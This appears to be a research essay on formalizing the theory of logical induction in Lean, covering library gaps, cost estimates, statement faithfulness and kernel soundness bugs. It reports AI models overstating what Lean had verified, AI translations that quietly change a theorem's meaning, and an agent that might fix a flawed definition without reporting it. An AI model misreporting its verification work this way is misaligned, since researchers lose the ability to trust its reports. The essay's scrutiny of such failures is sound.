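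The written proofs assume that a theory that represents computable functions proves every true claim about a finished computation. Representability guarantees only that some formula represents the function that checks all proofs with at most f(n) symbols, but the theorem is about a particular sentence, "there is no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols". The theory also has to prove that the formula and the sentence agree, which Peano arithmetic can do. A formal version could assume enough arithmetic to prove this, or use the formula to define the sentence.

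### What these theorems add to a mechanization

For many of the earlier theorems, a mechanization could use any type of sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and prove separately that the market is computable. But the sentence χₙ contains a description of the market's program, so constructing it requires codes for formulas, a proof that the theory represents computable functions, and a proof that the market is computable. The weaker existence theorem doesn't help because it gives prices without a program, and the theory can't prove what all the prices are if no program computes them.

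A user can still postpone this work. The proof of paradox resistance uses only two facts about χₙ. A program can write it efficiently, and in every consistent world, it is true exactly when its price on day n is below p. A Lean version could take both facts as hypotheses, and the proof would then need no codes. Introspection can be treated in the same way. But until someone constructs such sentences, the theorem might not apply to any.

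Much of the construction is available in Lean 4 in Formalized Formal Logic's *Foundation*, a library whose main developers are Shogo Saito and Mashu Noguchi. By May 2026 it included the completeness theorem for first-order logic and both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It also covers provability logic, the study of the general laws that provability obeys, but none of the theorems above depends on those laws. The project's online book, *Formalized Formal Logic*, gives the exact statements.

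| Needed for logical induction | Available in Lean | Still to add |
|---|---|---|
| Codes for formulas, and substitution on codes | Both, defined inside arithmetic | Codes for rational prices |
| A formula for every computable function | A formula for every set that a program can list | A proof that the function has only one value for each input |
| The diagonal lemma | For formulas with one free variable | A second variable for the day |
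| Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes its own consistency | Yes, as a case of a theorem about theories that are true of the natural numbers | Nothing |

The second row needs the most work. A program can list all triples of a day, a sentence and its price, so the library provides a formula Price(n, s, v) that the theory proves for exactly those triples. If φ costs 75 cents, the theory proves "φ costs 75 cents" and does not prove "φ costs 90 cents". But the theory may not refute the second claim, and then it can't prove that every price of φ is below 80 cents, as χₙ requires.

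The standard repair is to change the formula so that v is the output of the first halting computation, the one with the smallest code. Once the theory has proved which computation comes first, it can rule out every other value. With this change, the theory only has to be consistent. The library's theorem also assumes that whenever the theory proves that a search succeeds, the search does succeed. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" does not satisfy that assumption, though it is consistent and the theorems in "Logical Induction" cover it.

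The library's method would make these additions easier. Its developers found writing derivations inside a formal theory very tedious, so they prove that a statement holds in every model of the axioms and then use the completeness theorem to conclude that a derivation exists. They used this method to show that a fragment of Peano arithmetic proves that 2ˣ exists for every x. A user could reason about the market's program in an arbitrary model, using Mathlib's ordinary lemmas and tactics.

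Formalized Formal Logic also lists Lawrence Paulson's proofs of both incompleteness theorems in Isabelle and Russell O'Connor's work on incompleteness in Coq, now Rocq. Paulson's 2013 proof of the second theorem concerns a theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are also hereditarily finite. It codes formulas as sets instead of numbers. An Isabelle user could reuse the coded formulas and the diagonal lemma, but would still have to represent the market's program, because an incompleteness proof only has to represent particular operations on formulas.

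O'Connor's 2005 proof of the first theorem includes the more general result that a weak theory of arithmetic represents every primitive recursive function. This may be enough for LIA. If MarketMaker uses the bounded search described earlier, and the deductive process lists the theorems with proofs of at most n characters, then a program can calculate the length of every loop in the algorithm in advance, so LIA is primitive recursive and the theory represents it. To cover other markets and an arbitrary computable f, a user could add Stephen Kleene's theorem that every computable function can be computed using a single search with a primitive recursive test. The user would then represent the search by its first success.

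## What has been machine-checked so far, at what cost, and why not the whole

Proof assistants have checked much of the mathematics that logical induction relies on, including Brouwer's theorem, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Cobham's description of the polynomial-time functions. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have checked the theory itself this way. A search of Lean's package index Reservoir, the preprint server arXiv and the forum LessWrong found no machine-checked version of the criterion, of LIA or of the theorem that LIA is a logical inductor. This is fairly weak evidence, because Reservoir lists only packages that meet its inclusion criteria and someone may have a private or unfinished version.

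The published work closest to a formalization of logical induction is probably Doty's betting market in Isabelle. It has prices and bets on sentences, but no days, no deductive process and no time limits for traders. Related parts of logic are also being formalized. Reservoir's *ProvabilityLogic* (2026) lists two September 2026 releases of a Lean package about the laws of provability.

### Trust between logical inductors

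In one current project, Anson Berns and a collaborator are studying when one logical inductor should trust another. AI models write the proofs and check them in Lean. The collaborator described the project publicly in 2026, after about two months of work.

Berns and a collaborator use logical inductors to model both human progress in science and philosophy and an AI system that improves over time. This lets them ask formally when people would be justified in trusting the AI, which bears on when an AI's repeated self-improvement could go well. They start from *Deference Done Better*, a philosophy paper on when to adopt someone else's opinions. Translated to logical inductors, its results give an abstract criterion of trustworthiness, and the researchers test proposals for trustworthy systems against it. Berns concentrates on negative results and the collaborator on positive ones.

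The self-trust theorem answers a question of this kind only when the adviser is the reasoner's own later self, not a different inductor. The logical induction criterion allows a deductive process to list falsehoods, so a logical inductor can be confidently wrong about arithmetic. Relying on a different inductor therefore requires a further condition that connects its evidence with the truth or with the reasoner's own evidence.

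Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work, and GPT 5.5 gave occasional second opinions. The researchers talk once a week and, in between, exchange raw transcripts of their AI conversations so that each can have an AI summarize whatever interests them. The collaborator asked Claude to verify everything in Lean but had not yet read the Lean proofs, or even the Lean statements of the theorems. The collaborator read the ordinary written proofs like a mathematics paper and asked the AI whether the Lean versions matched them. This had already exposed several large gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified, and the collaborator expected to find more.

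There is no settled list of theorems yet. The collaborator released a folder of chats, summaries and recorded meetings, warned that some of it was probably "AI slop", and planned to rewrite the results by hand before publishing them properly. The collaborator also listed limits of the model, including that it does not account for self-fulfilling prophecies.

Nor did the collaborator say which definition of a logical inductor the Lean code uses. Lean can check theorems about logical inductors without containing the theory, because a user can assume whatever properties they need:

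```lean
structure AssumedInductor (S : Type) where
  price : ℕ → S → ℝ
  limit : S → ℝ
  converges : ∀ φ, Filter.Tendsto (fun n => price n φ)
    Filter.atTop (nhds (limit φ))
```

This structure describes any market whose prices converge, including one that prices every sentence at 50 cents forever. A theorem about all such markets applies to logical inductors only if the paper's proof of convergence, which Lean would not have checked, is correct. To remove this assumption, someone would have to define traders and exploitation in Lean and prove convergence from those definitions. The trust project could reasonably postpone this, since its questions build on the 2016 paper's results.

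### What comparable projects cost

Several teams have recently published figures for formalizing research mathematics with AI. Reservoir's *Clawristotle* describes two projects in which a person chose the theorem, set the definitions and checked the final statement, while AI agents wrote the Lean code. The agents repeatedly criticized, planned, proved and simplified, and sent hard lemmas to Aristotle, an online theorem prover. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a student describes using Claude Opus 4.7 to check a paper on rounding numbers.

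| | Plasma theorem (*Clawristotle*) | Vanishing theorem (*Clawristotle*) | Rounding paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | One theorem | One theorem | Eight theorems |
| Lean code | 10,445 lines | 5,061 lines | Over 5,000 lines |
| Time | 10 days | 35 days | Nearly two workdays |
| Lines per day | About 1,040 | About 145 | About 2,500 |
| Use of AI | About $6,300 | About $15,000 | Over a third of a weekly subscription limit |

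The first theorem is about a plasma, a gas of charged particles, in a space that wraps around in all three directions. The theorem is that in any smooth, positive steady state, the particles' velocities follow the bell curve of thermal equilibrium. According to Reservoir, the mathematician wrote 229 prompts and the AI took over 27,200 turns during the ten days, or roughly one prompt for every 120 turns.

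The second is Alexander Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result in algebraic geometry. Its Lean code is half as long but cost more than twice as much, about $3 a line instead of 60 cents. Length is a poor guide to cost, even within the same project. Neither figure includes the human's time.

The student who checked the rounding paper had little experience with proof assistants beyond one class. Claude first turned the paper into a written checklist, then worked through it. After half a workday it had produced nearly 2,000 lines. Four of the eight theorems had proofs, a fifth had one after a slight change, two depended on extra assumptions that Claude had added, and one was still open. Most of the remaining time went to those last three.

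When the student asked Claude to remove the added assumptions, it eventually found a counterexample. The paper's definition of "rounding to odd" missed certain cases, and even the corrected definition behaved strangely for numbers with one digit of precision. UW PLSE concludes that the process is smooth only if the written proofs are correct and spell out their helper lemmas. Someone starting on logical induction could save time by correcting the known slips, such as the empty set of worlds in Budgeter's definition, before handing the proofs to an agent.

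*EconCSLib* (Garg 2026), a project on economics and computation, reports much lower costs. It describes complete Lean versions of eleven papers, seven of them Garg's own and four classics. Each took slightly less than a week's quota on a $200-a-month account, or about $50. Some of the difference from *Clawristotle* is probably due to pricing, since Garg paid a flat subscription and the *Clawristotle* figures are charges for each use. The Lean versions also share a library of about 95,000 lines, more than half of it on probability, so later ones can reuse work done for earlier ones.

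Garg has partly formalized three more papers. Two lack only results from computational complexity, which Garg considers outside the library's scope and is waiting for others to supply. Logical induction also needs such results, because most of its theorems depend on traders that run in polynomial time.

The closest match in subject is a proof about the Laver function, a short program whose first four outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 4 and whose fifth is too large for any computer to store. In 2025 Renrui Qi proved, assuming a very strong axiom of set theory, that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this program always halts. Qi's paper went through four versions and reached 42 pages. It uses methods from googology, a mostly recreational study of huge numbers, and FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) explains that few referees know both googology and set theory.

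Liang Yu, a professor at Nanjing University, asked a team at Peking University to check the proof in Lean instead. Zhiyuan Zhang did all the formalization with AI agents based on Opus 4.8. The AI expanded the manuscript into a more detailed text, then translated that into Lean, while the team repaired and refined the proof. "Logical Induction" is about three times as long and also combines programs, provability and fast-growing functions. Zhang's work suggests that one person with AI agents could formalize it.

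### An estimate for logical induction

No published estimate seems to exist for logical induction, so the following is a rough calculation based on these projects. It assumes the user imports Brouwer's theorem and builds on Complexitylib for running times and on the Foundation library for arithmetic.

The theorems about how logical inductors behave are the easiest part to compare with existing libraries. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) describes a library of about 158,000 lines that covers 804 results, or roughly 200 lines each. It includes theorems about markets without arbitrage, so some of its arguments resemble those about traders in "Logical Induction". *From Agents to Axioms* presents a library of statistical learning theory with 412 theorems and lemmas in 20,080 lines, or about 50 lines each, but the 412 include small helper lemmas. For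 the theorems and main lemmas of "Logical Induction", 100 to 200 lines each seems reasonable.

Some of those lines go to steps that are short on paper. IssaRice spends a paragraph on one phrase in the proof of the Fixed Point Lemma, the "natural inclusion" of a finite-dimensional cube in the space of all valuations. A point of the cube gives prices only for the traded sentences. The inclusion turns it into a valuation, which gives every sentence a price, by pricing the remaining sentences at 0. A Lean user would have to define this map and prove that it is continuous.

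| Part of the theory | Lines of Lean | Basis for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, the Fixed Point Lemma, Budgeter, TradingFirm and the weaker existence theorem | 2,000–5,000 | Elementary arguments; Lyu and Li derived Nash's theorem from Brouwer's in 584 lines |
| Proof that LIA is computable | 3,000–10,000 | Codes for formulas, fractions and truth tables |
| Theorems about behaviour | 7,000–14,000 | About 70 results at 100–200 lines each |
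| Running times of traders | 4,000–10,000 | About a dozen traders at 300–800 lines each |
| Sentences about the market's own prices | 4,000–10,000 | A large program described inside arithmetic |

The total is about 20,000 to 50,000 lines. For comparison, *Have a thing?* (2025), which studies a new system of arithmetic, needed over 35,000 lines of Isabelle, including a substantial foundational theory of recursive functions. That project had to build some of what a Lean user could now import, but it did not involve markets.

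At the two rates from *Clawristotle*, 20,000 lines would cost at least $12,000 and 50,000 lines up to $150,000. The work would take between three weeks and most of a year. The work in the first row would cost between about $1,200 and $15,000 and give a checked proof that there are prices no efficient trader exploits, though not that a program can find them. Adding the work in the second row would complete the existence theorem, for $3,000 to $45,000 in all.

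Garg's experience suggests a far lower cost. If logical induction needed ten times as much AI use as one of the economics papers, a subscription would cover it for about $500. The cost depends at least as much on how someone pays for the AI as on the number of lines. A plausible middle guess is a few months of one person's part-time attention and a few thousand dollars, but this could easily be wrong because the second, fourth and fifth rows involve encodings and running times. There are few finished projects to compare with in those areas, and they are where Garg chose to stop.

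The spending would also come early. Min, He and colleagues argue in a position paper that real formalization projects need many interdependent axioms, definitions and lemmas before anyone can state the target theorems. For logical induction, these would cover sentences, worlds, features, traders and running times. An agent could spend its first week on them without proving anything that a reader of the 2016 paper would recognize as a result.

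### Why nobody has done it yet

None of the researchers mentioned here has said publicly why the theory has not been machine-checked. Their comments on other projects support some explanations better than others.

The best-supported explanation is the amount of work formalization took before 2026. Garg calls writing Lean code "tedious and difficult" and says that in early 2026 general-purpose AI models became good enough to check non-trivial research. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes trying specialized AI provers from recent papers and finding that none really helped. They were designed to prove individual theorems, which is only a small part of formalizing a theory. So for most of the decade since "Logical Induction" appeared, a person would have had to write nearly all of those 20,000 to 50,000 lines.

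Before the current tools existed, people wrote long formal proofs by hand when they cared enough about the theorem. O'Connor and Paulson formalized Gödel's theorems, and Gäher, Kunze and Balbach formalized the Cook–Levin theorem. The amount of work therefore can't be the whole reason that logical induction hasn't been fully formalized. Those theorems are in standard textbooks, while logical induction has a much smaller audience, so the same work would have served fewer people.

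Missing libraries only partly explain why the whole proof has not been checked. Garg's two stalled papers show that a lack of formalized complexity theory can stop a project, and Lean users had no convenient version of Brouwer's theorem for years. But Isabelle already had both Brouwer's theorem and Paulson's incompleteness proofs when *Logical Induction* came out in 2016. An Isabelle user could have proved the weaker existence theorem then, since it needs no theory of running times. Ordinary computability is no longer an obstacle in Lean either. *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* builds on what Mathlib already provides.

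Few people know both logical induction and a proof assistant well, though this probably mattered more in the past. FrenzyMath makes a similar point about the shortage of referees for Qi's proof. The rounding paper shows that AI now supplies much of the skill with Lean, but its author insists that users must still know enough to tell whether the definitions and statements are right. People who understand the theory are now best placed to begin, even if they have never used Lean.

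Another possible reason is that nobody seriously doubts the main results. The known errors are slips with short repairs, and it is easy to follow why TradingFirm inherits the profits of its members. Alignment researchers have behaved differently when a proof failed. Lorell's *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* concerns a theorem about "natural latents", variables that capture what two observed quantities have in common. Roughly, if a random variable captures this with a small error, then some function of the observed data does so with an error at most C times as large. Lorell and John Wentworth thought they had proved this with C = 9, until Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw.

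A year later, Lorell spent about a month working with AI models in Lean and obtained a checked proof with C = 1,771. Readers used the same methods to reduce the constant to 698, then 96, and eventually below 7. One of them had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture before Lorell announced the result, and connected the new proof to it. Another researcher had spent two weeks on the problem with Claude Fable and a further week trying to formalize the argument, but gave up because Claude kept finding and fixing flaws.

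Lorell's theorem attracted this work because it looked useful and nobody knew whether it was true. For logical induction, a checked proof would mostly confirm what readers already believe, which is a weaker incentive but still a reason to do it once checking takes little effort. The student with the rounding paper already believed the theorems and found errors anyway, and Garg formalized published papers, including classics, without particular reason to suspect them.

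There is less evidence that researchers moved on to other subjects. Those who still work on logical induction tend to extend or revise it, as Berns and the collaborator do with trust and *Market Logic II* does with the underlying logic. Mechanizing the old theorems would help such work only indirectly, by replacing assumptions with proofs. It would also require human judgment, which Berns's collaborator still considers a bottleneck. The AI can produce proofs much faster than the collaborator can understand them, and the collaborator had already slowed down for a couple of weeks to work through the results personally.

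## Whether a checked theorem says what the paper says

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the paper's, so somebody has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This matters especially for logical induction, because many mistakes in the definitions would make the main theorem easier to prove.

### Four questions about Lean code

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. A month later, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out four questions to ask before believing that a machine has checked a theorem, particularly if an AI wrote the code:

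1. Does the Lean statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, using only the standard axioms?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The post illustrates question 1 with Fermat's last theorem. A hasty version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it.

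Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader could easily assume so. For example, one paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4.

Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who had carefully checked the hardest of them, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is a reasonable argument for the classification, since leaving out or misdefining a group would probably make the theorem false. It is a poor argument for the existence of logical inductors,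 because that theorem states that some market is safe from all efficient traders, and it would stay true if a mistake in the definitions hindered the traders.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by AI models applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. The review left twenty smaller discrepancies for later, and in most of them the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page was about the real thing the definition stood for. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, so anyone publishing a checked proof should record which version checked it.

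### Almost Goldbach's conjecture

One form of Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately got a misleading version past Lean. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. Instead of requiring p + q = n, Karazoupis required the difference to be 0, and the primes 3 and 3 then work for every n. A shortened version of the trick is:

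```lean
theorem almost_goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

Six kernels correctly accepted Karazoupis's version, because the formal statement is true. Testing the result exposed the trick, since for n = 20 the theorem gives 3 and 3, which add up to 6 instead of 20. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and the pair had the right sum only for 6.

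Someone could accidentally make a similar mistake with logical induction by storing a trader's net worth in a type without negative numbers, so that every loss counts as 0. Take an undecided sentence with price p. A trader who buys a share gains 1 − p in worlds where the sentence is true, and a trader who sells one gains p in worlds where it is false. If both trade every day, their gains add up to $1 a day, so at least one of them gains without limit. With no losses counted, that trader exploits the market. No market would then be a logical inductor, and any theorem that starts "every logical inductor" would be vacuously true.

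### Can software check the translation?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no software can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook with an infinite list of polynomials. For one polynomial p on the list, the author defines N as the smallest n for which p(n, x₁, ..., xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

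If N exists, the remark is simple algebra. But N doesn't exist if there is a solution for every n, and then the remark refers to nothing and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. When k is at least 9, no program can decide in general whether N exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues add that resolving such ambiguities can be even harder, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

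Lean gives no warning here, because its function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Then r becomes 1 and Lean accepts the algebra. This happens with the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, which has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n.

The result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but someone translating a single paper only has to settle the cases in that paper where an object might not exist. "Logical Induction" has a few, such as Budgeter's smallest factor when no worlds are plausible, or the value that a formula defines when no number satisfies it. In each case, the person translating can prove that the object exists or add its existence as a hypothesis, where readers will see it.

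Bastounis and colleagues also show that a correct Lean proof doesn't establish that the written proof is correct. In one of their examples, a user gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0. The user asked for this argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

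They found larger differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one lemma, the written paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs m + 5. They say only that the Lean code doesn't check the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reports something similar for Anthropic's Lean proof of that theorem. The final statement is right, but some intermediate results cover only the special case the proof needs. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error.

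Lean could therefore confirm the theorems of logical induction without confirming the 2016 proofs. An AI agent that reached the empty set of worlds in Budgeter's definition would probably fix the definition and continue, and nobody would learn of the mistake unless the agent reported it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) presents a system that follows a written proof closely in Lean, so that gaps in the argument stay visible. So far, the system has been demonstrated only in Euclidean geometry.

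AI models have a mixed record as reviewers of translations. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and had mostly used other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done. The user could not find one that was accurate.

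In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had more success with individual statements. Their test accepts a translation if it compiles and two AI judges from different model families agree that it is faithful. It matched the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases and rarely accepted an unfaithful translation. Access to Lean's feedback helped an agent produce more statements that compile, but nearly half of the additional statements failed the test, so an agent that aims only for code that compiles will often change the meaning.

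### When the kernel is wrong

All this assumes that the kernel works. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive integer and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in the kernel.

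*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean users can define new types that take parameters, as "list of numbers" takes "numbers". In certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped any parameter that the definition didn't otherwise use, without checking it. Someone could hide an ill-formed expression there and get the kernel to accept a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Ordinary Lean code can't do this because an earlier check catches the expression, but a program can send the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reported a short version of the exploit on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a repair an hour later.

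The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda did check the dropped parameters, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. According to the notes on the repair (Lean, 2026), the kernel bug could be exploited even under Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as evidence against relying on independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and recommended smaller kernels instead. Isabelle and HOL Light derive new types from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. But two days later de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity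 to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

Selsam then found three more ways to prove a contradiction, listed in the notes for Lean's September release (Lean, 2026). Nanoda accepted one of those too, so a second kernel helps but is no guarantee. Since October, Lean has come with four extra kernels, which *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that a certain set theory is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so there is also a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

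For logical induction, errors in the kernel are a much smaller risk than wrong definitions. Only deliberately constructed input triggers the known bugs, and a user can run all the kernels with one command. But as the Goldbach experiment showed, every kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

### Wrong definitions that would pass

The definition of exploitation is one place where a small slip would be serious. Here are a correct version, which puts the net worths from every day into one set, and a wrong one:

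```lean
def exploits {World : Type} (worth : ℕ → World → ℝ)
    (plausible : ℕ → Set World) : Prop :=
  BddBelow {x : ℝ | ∃ n, ∃ W ∈ plausible n, worth n W = x} ∧
  ¬ BddAbove {x : ℝ | ∃ n, ∃ W ∈ plausible n, worth n W = x}

def exploitsWrong {World : Type} (worth : ℕ → World → ℝ)
    (plausible : ℕ → Set World) : Prop :=
  ∃ n, BddBelow {x : ℝ | ∃ W ∈ plausible n, worth n W = x} ∧
    ¬ BddAbove {x : ℝ | ∃ W ∈ plausible n, worth n W = x}
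```

In the wrong version, "∃ n" comes before the sets, so each set contains the values for a single day. By that day the trader has traded only finitely many sentences, so the set is finite and has an upper bound. No trader can meet this definition, so every computable market would be a logical inductor and the existence theorem could be proved in a few lines.

Other mistakes would also pass the kernel, but each has a test that would expose it.

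| Mistake | Effect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation has to happen within one day | Every computable market qualifies | Prove that a trader who buys "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day exploits a market that never changes the price |
| A trader has to be faster than every polynomial, not just one | There are no traders, so every computable market qualifies | Prove that the trader who compares φ with "not not φ" is efficient |
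| The time limit depends on the number of digits in n, not on n | There are too few traders | Prove that the trader in the convergence proof is efficient |
| Net worth can't be negative | No market qualifies | Prove that a logical inductor exists |
| The existence theorem covers some deductive process, not every one | The proof can choose a contradictory process | Prove the theorem for Peano arithmetic, and that some world is always plausible |
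| The existence theorem leaves out computability | There may be no program that finds the prices | Prove that the prices meet Mathlib's definition of computability |

The mistake about digits is easy to make because programs usually receive numbers in binary. On day 1,000,000, a trader's time limit would be polynomial in 20, the number of binary digits, instead of in 1,000,000. Writing the order for φ and "not not φ" takes about log n steps, so a trader that does only this would still finish in time and would not reveal the mistake. The trader in the convergence proof would run out of time because it has to mention the prices of all earlier days.

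Proving convergence is also a good test of the whole criterion. If the criterion is too weak, some market with oscillating prices may satisfy it, making convergence impossible to prove. Nobody can prove that logical inductors exist if the criterion is so strong that no market satisfies it. A user should therefore prove both theorems from the same definition. A Lean structure that assumes convergence, like the one shown earlier, doesn't provide this test.

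Even that would not catch every mistake. One, mentioned earlier, is requiring every world to make all theorems of first-order logic true from the first day. Prices would still converge, and the weaker existence theorem would still hold. A user could catch this mistake by proving that, before the process has listed anything, some plausible world makes "for every x, ψ(x)" true and "ψ(3)" false.

It would also help to run the program on a small case, such as the earlier example with two traders, and check that LIA reproduces the prices there. This is like trying n = 20 in the Goldbach theorem.

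Comparator, a tool documented on Reservoir, makes it practical for a person to review the definitions. The person puts the definitions and the theorem in a "challenge" file, and the AI supplies a solution in another file. Comparator checks that the solution proves the theorem in the challenge file and uses only the permitted axioms. For logical induction, the reviewer could read the challenge file and the library definitions it depends on, and leave the kernels to check the proofs. The tests could go in the same file, as extra theorems for the AI to prove.

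### Fast or careful formalization

AI can now write formal proofs faster than people can read them, and mathematicians disagree about how to use this ability. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but worry about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They think a bad formalization of known results is worse than none, because it wastes money and could discourage people from producing a good one.

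Avigad and colleagues mainly argue that formal code is worth little if nobody uses it. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing that another team was already working on. That team found it easier to discard the AI's code and write their own, still with AI's help, than to clean it up. Claude wrote Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, but Buzzard is continuing a separate formalization of a more modern proof. Nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so Avigad and colleagues think the value of formalizing them lies in what people can do with the result. They accept that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was different, because the Lean proof helped show that a new theorem was correct.

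Tau Ceti is a library that AI writes under human direction. According to its description on Reservoir, the project is meant to build a large, reusable library efficiently, rather than to curate and digest mathematics as Mathlib does. By October it had over 3 million lines, according to de Moura, compared with Mathlib's 2.5 million.

Avigad and colleagues would probably treat logical induction like Fermat's last theorem, since few people doubt its main results. They would want definitions of traders and markets that others could build on, for example to study trust between logical inductors or to change the underlying logic. Someone who favors speed could reply that nobody seems to have produced a careful formalization in ten years, while a rough one might cost a few thousand dollars. The rough one would show that the slips in the paper are harmless, and an AI could tidy it up later.

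The sphere-packing project suggests that tidying up later can take more work than starting again. But logical induction is small enough that people can write and review the definitions slowly, and AI can write the proofs quickly. Anyone can later replace an ugly proof without affecting the theorems that use it, but changing a definition could break every proof that depends on it.

### Whether the criterion is the right one

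Even a perfectly faithful formalization would show only what follows from the criterion. Lean could confirm that LIA satisfies twelve of the seventeen desiderata, but the claim that satisfying them makes for good reasoning is not a theorem.

A critic could accept every proof and still reject the criterion. The criterion allows a reasoner to hold absurd beliefs for the first billion years, as long as no trader can profit from this forever. It also assumes classical logic, which *Market Logic II* criticizes. And some people may care more about desideratum 13, growing confidence in true general statements, than about the properties for which Garrabrant and colleagues had to give it up.

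A formal version would make such objections easier to explore, because a user could change a definition and see which proofs fail. Choosing between the resulting theories would still depend on what people want from a reasoner.
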